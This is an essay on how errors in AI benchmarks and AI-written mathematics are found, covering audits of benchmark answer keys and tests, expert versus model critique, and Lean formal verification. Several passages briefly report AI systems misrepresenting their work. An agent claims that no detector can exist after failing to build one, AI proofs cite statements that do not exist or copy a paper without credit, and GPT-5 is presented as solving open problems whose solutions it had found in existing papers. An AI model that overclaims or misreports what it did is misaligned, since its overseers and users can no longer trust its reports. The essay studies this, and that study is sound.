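Researchers planted the errors in most of the experiments described so far, but AI benchmarks contain errors that people made by accident. A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, or a set of programming tasks with tests that score the result automatically. Several organisations checked benchmark items before release, then checked them more thoroughly as AI systems improved.

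A wrong answer key is a human error that causes a benchmark to mark a correct AI answer as wrong. A programming test that is too lenient lets a bad answer pass.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of extra effort, because the later checkers usually had better AI tools as well as more reviewers, and some checked only items that already seemed suspicious.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and explained the answers. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. A question could go forward only if leading AI models failed to answer it.

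About 13,000 questions passed that filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers then chose the final set. The organisers estimated that a review would take 3 to 5 minutes. They asked reviewers to check that the answer made sense, but excused them from this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Most questions were meant to be at graduate level or above, so for many of the questions in the benchmark, probably only the author had worked out the answer before it was included.

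FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, later audited the chemistry and biology answers. It used one of its agents and independent specialists to examine 321 text-only questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes FutureHouse's more exact figure for the contradicted answers, 29% ± 3.7 percentage points.

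FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. Requiring models to fail does favour questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. Suppose, for illustration, that these were 70,000 different questions and that 3% of them, or 2,100, had a wrong official answer. If models failed all 2,100, those questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached human reviewers.

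An answer can conflict with a published paper and still be right, because some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot look up. Phan and colleagues therefore checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, using several experts and giving the original authors a chance to reply. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, confirming the answer required a decades-old paper or a basic concept that all but one reviewer had missed.

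In this case, the more demanding procedure gave the lower error rate. Consulting more experts and getting replies from authors can rule out false claims of flaws as well as expose real flaws. But authors have a reason to defend their answers, the organisers had an interest in a low error rate, and FutureHouse had an interest in showing what its agent could find. The true error rate for these subjects could plausibly be anywhere between the two results.

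Phan and colleagues had experts from US research universities audit two samples of 200 questions from the benchmark as a whole. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions of the kinds that had caused trouble, such as those relying on rounded numbers. The second audit produced an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%. Because this estimate came after these repairs, the original five-minute reviews had probably let through more errors than it reflects.

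### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench gives an AI model a problem reported in an open-source program and asks it to fix the code. The model can't see the tests that will score its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two human checks of these problems. In 2024, expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three working independently on each. This review produced a set of 500 problems called SWE-bench Verified.

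For the second check, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

One of these problems is to make a diagram tool show the types of variables in Python code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a second problem, the tests cover three reported bugs but the description includes only one. Both problems had passed the 2024 review.

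The first check used three engineers per problem, which is more careful than a five-minute review, so lack of effort may not be the main reason it missed flaws. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject. If a model has already written such a solution, the reviewer can run the test on it and see it fail, which is closer to confirming a flaw than to finding one.

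OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
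- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they consulted the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The agents and researcher found 80% as many broken tasks as the engineers did, with far fewer human judgements per task. The largest difference was in tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI doesn't give the hours spent on either review, so nobody can calculate the time per flaw from these results.

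An individual who audited the whole benchmark reached somewhat lower figures than OpenAI. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI also counted tasks with lenient tests, which are broken but still solvable. Without those tasks, its two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

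### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Confirming an answer by solving the problem again could take about as long.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said that most of the flags were probably valid and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later it released a corrected version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems (38%) were corrected or removed.

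The final figure is higher than the share flagged in May, which suggests that the review kept finding errors after the first announcement. The changelog doesn't give the number of reviewers or their hours. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were small but critical, and scores rose across the board on the new version while the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect this if the old answer key had marked correct answers as wrong.

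| Benchmark | First check | Second check | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | One to three reviews of 3 to 5 minutes, then final selection | FutureHouse: an AI literature agent and outside specialists, on 321 text-only questions | 29% of answers conflict with published research |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Same | Organisers: several experts, with replies from authors | About 18% disputed |
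| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Same | Experts from US universities, on two samples of 200 questions | 15.4% disputed, after repairs |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three engineers per problem | Six or more engineers per problem, on 138 problems that o3 often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Not described in OpenAI's audit | An AI filter on all 731 tasks, then agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task, on the 286 flagged | 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 |
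| FrontierMath | Vetting by expert mathematicians | AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% of the 350 |

### Why 59.4% is not an error rate

At least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed are flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that figure as applying to the whole benchmark. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions were more likely to be among the 138, because such tests make a model fail.

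The 82 flawed problems make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. The true share is probably higher, because a model can pass a flawed problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. An audit of failures would also tend to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass them. OpenAI would have had to audit a random sample of the 362 to find out how common such problems are.

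The SWE-bench Pro percentages have a similar weakness. They are shares of all 731 tasks, but the 445 that the filter didn't flag received no deeper review and were all assumed to be sound. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but no model could score above 75% if a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable. Either some of those tasks are solvable, or the models passed them by guessing or remembering details. In both cases, a list of failures doesn't fully show which tasks are broken.

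### Strong models as pointers to flaws

The same selection effect that distorts an error rate makes an audit cheaper. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on sound questions, and m the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. When the model disagrees with the key, the probability that the key is wrong is:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

As *a* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks, and a larger share of the disagreements comes from wrong keys. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark of 500 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The model matches a wrong key 10% of the time, so in every row it disagrees with 45 of the 50 wrong keys.

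| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Disagreements to check | Share caused by a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 10% |
| 50% | 270 | 17% |
| 90% | 90 | 50% |
| 98% | 54 | 83% |

If a specialist needs three hours to settle each disagreement, finding the 45 wrong keys takes 1,350 hours with the weakest model and 162 with the strongest. The time per wrong key falls from 30 hours to under four because there are fewer disagreements to settle.

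The weakest model's disagreements with the answer key don't help to find wrong keys, because wrong keys are no more common among them than in the whole benchmark. Models were almost as unhelpful when Humanity's Last Exam came out. The best score Phan and colleagues reported was 13.4%, so a disagreement with the key almost always looked like an ordinary mistake by the model. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of the easier FrontierMath tiers, and a disagreement had become a good reason to recheck the key. OpenAI also says better models help expose benchmark flaws that used to be too costly or impractical to find at scale.

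Agreement between models is further evidence of a flaw. The changelog for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with a wording error. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author intended. Models are unlikely to reach the same 12-digit number through unrelated mistakes, so a match like this suggests that the question or the key is wrong. Models with similar training can still make the same mistake, which is one reason to have a person confirm the flaw.

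Some checks of this kind remain hard even after someone has raised a specific doubt. One claim in the discussion of FutureHouse's audit is that nobody has ever found a snakefly, a small predatory insect, in New Zealand. A checker who stopped there would have accepted a false statement, because according to an encyclopedia of insects cited in the same discussion, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, although the insects did not become established.

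Disagreement also can't reveal a wrong key that the models accept, either because they make the same mistake as the question's author or because they saw the key in training. In the invented benchmark, five of the 50 wrong keys never appear among the disagreements. If training data included the answer key, m would rise, more wrong keys would stay hidden, and the model's score would go up.

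## What do specialists and outside consultation add?

The second audits of benchmarks combined extra effort, better tools and specialist reviewers, so we can't tell from them what specialist knowledge adds by itself. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) asked 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians to judge whether six short proofs were valid, with no time limit. This study comes closer to isolating the effect of specialist knowledge because the two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. According to a summary in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians recognised these three as invalid, while the students did so about half the time, no better than chance.

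### What an expert notices

Inglis and Alcock also tracked where people looked. The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests the mathematicians were working out what justified each step. Written proofs leave out many of these justifications, so a reader has to notice that a step needs one, work out what the author had in mind and decide whether it holds.

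Suppose someone wants to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. They write n = 3m, square it to get n² = 9m², and point out that 9m² is a multiple of 3. This argument assumes its conclusion, but the algebra is correct, so rechecking the formulas won't reveal the flaw, however long the reader spends. A reader who knows where the proof should start can see the error in the first line.

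Experts also know how work commonly goes wrong. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, describe mathematicians recognising a familiar situation and judging whether the proof handles it properly. For example, if part of a proof about every number x begins "Let x be a number", x should not have appeared earlier, because the earlier use might bring in an assumption about it.

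Experts have a better idea of which step to suspect and how to test it. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians and found that they used examples as well as formal and informal deduction. The choice of example matters. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries small numbers in order could easily stop too soon. Someone who notices the 41 would instead try n = 41, which makes all three terms multiples of 41.

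People without this knowledge can also object to the wrong things. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four arguments for the same theorem, only one of which was a proof. Inglis and Alcock report that the students' verdicts were no better than chance. Some also treated errors as important in a passage that had no effect on whether the argument worked.

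How much an evaluator needs to know depends on the check. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes bounded checks, such as substituting a proposed solution back into its equation, from unbounded ones, such as deciding which of two growth laws suits a population. A student who couldn't have solved the equation can still do the substitution, but choosing the growth law takes roughly the competence needed to build the model.

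Judging a critique also takes some knowledge. In *LeanSide* (2026), students who received automated feedback on their proofs mostly relied on their own mathematical judgement to assess it, especially when the disputed step was easy to check from the surrounding lines.

### Specialists and searchers

GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-specialists got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and, according to the benchmark directory Steel.dev, more than 30 minutes.

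Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-specialists about 12%. According to LabIndex, another benchmark directory, the specialists' accuracy rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes found afterwards.

GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to answer with web search, so the gap between specialists and non-specialists is probably larger than it would be for ordinary specialist work. GPQA also measures how well people answer questions rather than how well they check answers. A non-specialist shown a worked solution with one suspicious step marked might do much better than 34%.

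AI models now outscore specialists on GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA's 198 hardest questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, while LabIndex reports 81.3% for experts on the same subset. The way the questions were selected inflates the experts' score. According to Vals AI, the subset consists of questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did.

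A specialist can therefore no longer check such a model just by answering the same questions. Suppose the specialist is right 81% of the time, the model is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When only one of them is right, it will be the model about 85% of the time. The specialist would have to examine the model's reasoning to find out who was wrong. Some of the model's remaining errors may also be due to invalid questions. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid, and a score of 96.3% leaves only about seven wrong answers.

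### Experts and models looking for flaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, a project first released in 2025, tested the ability to find flaws more directly. They assembled five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed:

- **Adversarial MedQA** contains models' answers to medical exam questions. Clinicians described the errors.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** contains step-by-step solutions to GPQA questions, including flawed ones that experts wrote.
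- **Modified TheoremQA** contains correct and flawed solutions, written by models, to problems that call for a theorem.
- **Python650** contains models' arguments for and against proposed computer programs. Experts explained what was wrong with the arguments.
- **CELS** contains models' answers about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts labelled each sentence as correct or flawed and wrote critiques.

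Even experts could mark only 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable, meaning that the question and its options were unambiguous.

Recchia and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether a solution, or a sentence in it, was flawed, and to identify the same flaw as the expert annotator. The table gives results for the first task as F1 scores, which combine the share of sound work that a judge passes with the share of passed work that is sound. A perfect score is 1. The table leaves out the "expert" results for GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA because they came from OpenAI's o3 model with access to the correct solutions, not from people.

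| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | Flaw identified, best model | Flaw identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Computer programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict for the wrong reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
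| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Where the experts beat the best model, their lead was always small enough to be due to chance. The best models clearly beat the experts on medical exam answers, on arguments about programs and at identifying flaws in legal answers. The comparison slightly favours the models because it uses the best of eight for each task. On Lojban, for example, only o3 matched the human expert.

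The clinician did especially poorly on the medical answers, scoring 0.55, not far above the 0.44 a judge would score by passing all 222 answers without reading them. But this was one clinician judging answers to exam questions, whereas the surgery result came from a majority vote of three clinicians judging single sentences. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians might have done better on the exam answers too.

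Experts scored lowest on arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, correctly identifying the problem with only 26% of them. An evaluator who knows that a program is broken may accept a critique that blames the wrong line. The low score may also reflect ambiguity, because skilled programmers often described the problems differently.

### Asking people who have worked on the question

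Consultation is a separate resource from time and the evaluator's own expertise. The evaluator has to find the right person, phrase the question so that person can answer it, and wait for the reply. Consultation is most worthwhile when the answer depends on unpublished information.

The researchers who rejected two AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues knew the subject from their own unpublished papers on the same questions, which they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed so much that a model trained on earlier data may no longer be reliable. The researchers scored the AI agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

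Anyone could see some of the flaws, such as both AI-written papers running onto a tenth page when the conference allows nine. Spotting others, such as the reliance on synthetic or hand-picked data, required general knowledge of machine learning. AI reviewers had already raised many of these problems while the agents were working, but they listed the serious ones alongside many minor complaints. The human experts singled out the choice of data as one of the most damaging flaws.

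The authors had already answered the questions themselves, so they also knew things no outside reviewer could have known. When the agent working on the second question failed to build a detector, it argued that no such detector could exist. An outsider could see that a few failed attempts don't prove this, and an AI reviewer made the same point. But only the authors could compare the claim with their own unpublished work on a detector. Both reviewing authors also recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early approaches, so they could tell that the agents had started sensibly and gone wrong later, which would have been hard to see from the finished papers.

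This private knowledge probably affected the explanations more than the verdicts. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, though they mostly gave a "weak reject" where the authors gave a clear rejection.

Consultation can also help when experts disagree. The 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study worked alone and split six to six on one proof. In Selden and Selden's experience, mathematicians who disagree about a proof often go through it together, filling in the missing steps until they agree that it works or find a mistake they can't repair.

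### When one specialist isn't enough

Specialist knowledge is often narrow. The GPQA "non-experts" who scored 34% had PhDs in neighbouring fields, according to AI-Radar. An evaluator who needs a chemist may therefore gain little from asking a biologist, and checking an output that covers several fields may take several specialists.

Suppose an AI system writes a report concluding that a former factory site is clean enough for housing. The report contains four chemical flaws, four legal flaws and one that involves both fields. A specialist catches three-quarters of the flaws in their own field in four hours and three-quarters of the remaining ones in the next four, but none in the other field. These numbers are invented.

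On average, a chemist would catch 3.75 flaws in eight hours. A chemist and a lawyer working four hours each would catch six, because the lawyer would find three flaws in the time it would take the chemist to find less than one more.

The ninth flaw could escape both the lawyer and the chemist. The law allows 200 milligrams of lead per kilogram of dry soil, and the report says that the site is safe because the laboratory measured 170. But the laboratory weighed the soil while it was still 20% water. Each kilogram contained only 0.8 kilograms of dry soil, so the correct figure is 170 / 0.8, or about 213, which is over the limit. The lawyer confirms the limit of 200, and the chemist confirms the measurement of 170. Unless one of them knows both that the limit is for dry soil and that the laboratory weighed wet soil, they will find the flaw only by talking to each other.

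The evaluator also has to realise that the report needs a lawyer, which is hard because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Osano cites research in which students' confidence that they understood technical material was only weakly related to how well they understood it. An evaluator who finds the legal section clear may see no reason to consult a lawyer.

As an easy precaution, the evaluator can ask each specialist to mark the statements they relied on but couldn't vouch for. The chemist would probably mark the legal limit, and the evaluator would then know to consult a lawyer and what to ask.

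## What do software tools settle, and what do they leave to people?

A specialist needs hours to check each output. Once someone has set up a software check, repeating it takes almost no work, but the result is only as useful as the question that person chose to check. Three common tools are tests that run a program, searches that compare claims with sources, and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step. Machine-written mathematics is the clearest example of what these tools leave to people, because in 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of proofs and only some were in a form that software could check.

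### Running code against tests

To test a program, a tester needs an input and the expected result. Suppose a function is meant to return the largest number in a list. The tester runs it on 3, 9 and 4 and expects 9, then on −5 and −2 and expects −2. If the function returns 0 for the second list, the tester has confirmed a flaw in under a second. If it returns 9 and −2, it works on those two lists but might still fail on an empty one.

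Most of the effort goes into choosing inputs and working out the correct results. People make mistakes in this too, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks.

In some areas of mathematics, a program can settle whether any proposed answer is valid. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) assembles such problems that are still unsolved and cites earlier work in which an AI system called FunSearch built unusually large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. Any two points determine the third on their line, so the checker computes that point for every pair and looks for it in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check almost at once. This settles whether the set is valid, but not whether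 a larger one exists, which requires a proof.

### Searching for sources

A program that checks factual claims picks out each claim or reference in a text, looks for a match in a collection of sources and compares the two. It can most easily establish whether a cited work exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The researchers used AI to tell invented references from real ones with abbreviated titles. If each paper had 30 references and a person took a minute to check each one, the same audit would take 1.25 million hours.

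A reference can be real and still not support the claim. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians graded AI-written proofs. One proof attributed its key step to "Proposition 9.1" of a real paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. A search for the title would have found the paper, but only a reader who opened and understood it could tell that the citation was false.

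The referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the 39 proofs, although several of the AI systems had tried to check their own references. Missing citations are particularly hard to catch with a tool that checks a reference list, because they aren't on the list. Several proofs of one result followed a published paper closely, down to its labels for points. Two of them didn't cite the paper at all, but a referee who knew it recognised it.

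Searches are also better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, said that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

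### Checking a proof with Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The process, known as formalisation, has three steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean.
2. They write a proof in enough detail for Lean to follow. They can mark an unfinished step with the word `sorry`, which Lean reports as a gap.
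3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof with no gaps or added assumptions, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and an evaluator doesn't need to check the argument, however long it is. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof but a short statement. With a Lean proof, a person would only have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem.

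Formalisation can also expose errors that reviewers have missed. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an attempt to formalise a paper with GPT-5.6-Sol, which began on 31 July. By the next day, the attempt had revealed gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong with. The model repaired both. But on 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on extra assumptions that didn't follow from those in the paper, so Lean had not verified the theorem as the paper stated it.

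### Proving the wrong statement

A formally verified proof can establish something other than what its author meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Compare two ways of writing it:

- **Intended:** for every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime and p + q = n.
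- **Written by mistake:** for every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n.

Proving the intended version of the conjecture would be a major achievement, but the mistaken formal version has a one-line proof: let p and q both be 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false, which in logic makes the whole "if … then" statement true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because it contains no error. To find the flaw, a person has to compare the formal statement, or specification, with the original conjecture.

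Such mistakes are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had two AI models search for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to mistranslations.

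AI checks miss such mistakes too. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to complete a proof gives some warning that a statement is false, but it can't expose the mistaken version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is true and easy to prove.

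One remedy is to make the comparison easier for a human reader. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises research in economics and computation, displays the paper's theorem beside the Lean version. An AI model that hasn't been given the paper also translates the Lean back into ordinary notation. In the Goldbach example, the word "if" in that translation could alert the reader. Errors at this step were still the most common problem the project found, including statements the Lean code assumed when it should have proved them. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that finds the Lean theorem corresponding to each theorem in a paper, assesses whether they match and traces what the formal proof depends on.

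Definitions can hide the same kind of error as statements. One proof in the First Proof exercise used an invented definition of "proper proximality", the property it was supposed to establish, and so addressed a different problem. If someone formalised a correct proof using a wrong definition, the theorem could look right, and a reader would discover the mistake only by checking how the code defined the term.

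### How errors surfaced in First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten problems and gave anyone a week to attempt them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and most assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that criticism from experts and others led OpenAI to reassess one solution it had first thought likely to be correct.

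Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the first round showed "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results". He said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models made mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make.

The organisers therefore ran the second round more formally. They tested four AI systems on ten new problems, which produced 39 solutions after a technical failure prevented one. Thirty specialists refereed them without knowing which system had written which, and each solution went to two or three referees. The editors' verdicts were:

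| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Rejected | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes. A solution with a mathematical error could still pass if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without further review. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system produced passing solutions to six of the ten problems.

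Some errors took little work to confirm. One solution relied on two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional rectangles. A referee scaled both rectangles by a factor of c, which multiplied the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither inequality could hold at every size. Two other solutions tried to prove statements that the people who wrote the problems already knew were false. Evaluators don't have that knowledge when a problem is unsolved.

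Other errors took specialist knowledge to find. One solution used a published theorem that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that it may fail in a negligible set of cases, as though it held everywhere. Those exceptions were what made the problem difficult. All three referees rejected the solution, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. In another solution, referees constructed a counterexample to a supporting result that the AI system had attributed to earlier papers.

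Referees could also spend a long time on a step without settling it. One solution cited two papers for a fact that neither proves in general. The referees thought the fact was probably true and worked out some ideas for proving it, but they disagreed over whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

The referees often saw routine parts worked out in meticulous detail while the hardest steps got only a vague sentence or a citation. Formalisation would have exposed such gaps, because Lean doesn't accept "by standard arguments" as a step, but it would not have caught the unattributed borrowing.

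### Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, applied the AI system Aletheia to 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia first screened its own attempts in ordinary mathematical language, leaving 212 candidate solutions for human experts to evaluate. The experts found 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully addressed the problem as intended.

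About 50 solutions were therefore mathematically sound but missed the point of the question. A formal proof of any of them would have had the same defect. For example, if a problem omits a condition its author took for granted, an AI system can find an easy answer that the wording allows.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) divides the 13 into five seemingly novel solutions and eight problems that already had a solution in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts only four open problems that Aletheia solved on its own. Any count of new results can fall if someone finds an older proof.

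An AI system produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. Lean could not settle what Erdős had meant, whether a human had supplied a key idea, or whether anyone had solved the problem before, so people had to work on those questions. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the website was vague and Erdős's intent was unclear. A forum participant with a record of finding overlooked solutions searched the literature and found none.

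### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings.

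About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For these, an evaluator can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript and whether the result is new. For the other 58%, a specialist must also check the argument. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

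OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, including by repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so the three withdrawn results probably had no complete formal proof. The corrected statements don't show that a formal proof was missing, because a manuscript can misstate a theorem that Lean has verified.

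Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors. This affects estimates of how many errors remain, because an internal audit may be working through the collection systematically, while outside specialists find errors only in the manuscripts they choose to read.

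Some of the manuscripts may deter those specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could let him confirm that the result was right, if he could read the formal statement, but it wouldn't make the manuscript any clearer.

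Formal proofs don't settle questions of credit either. OpenAI released ten other results in August, all with Lean proofs, but some mathematicians objected to how the company had treated earlier work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a formal version in Lean.

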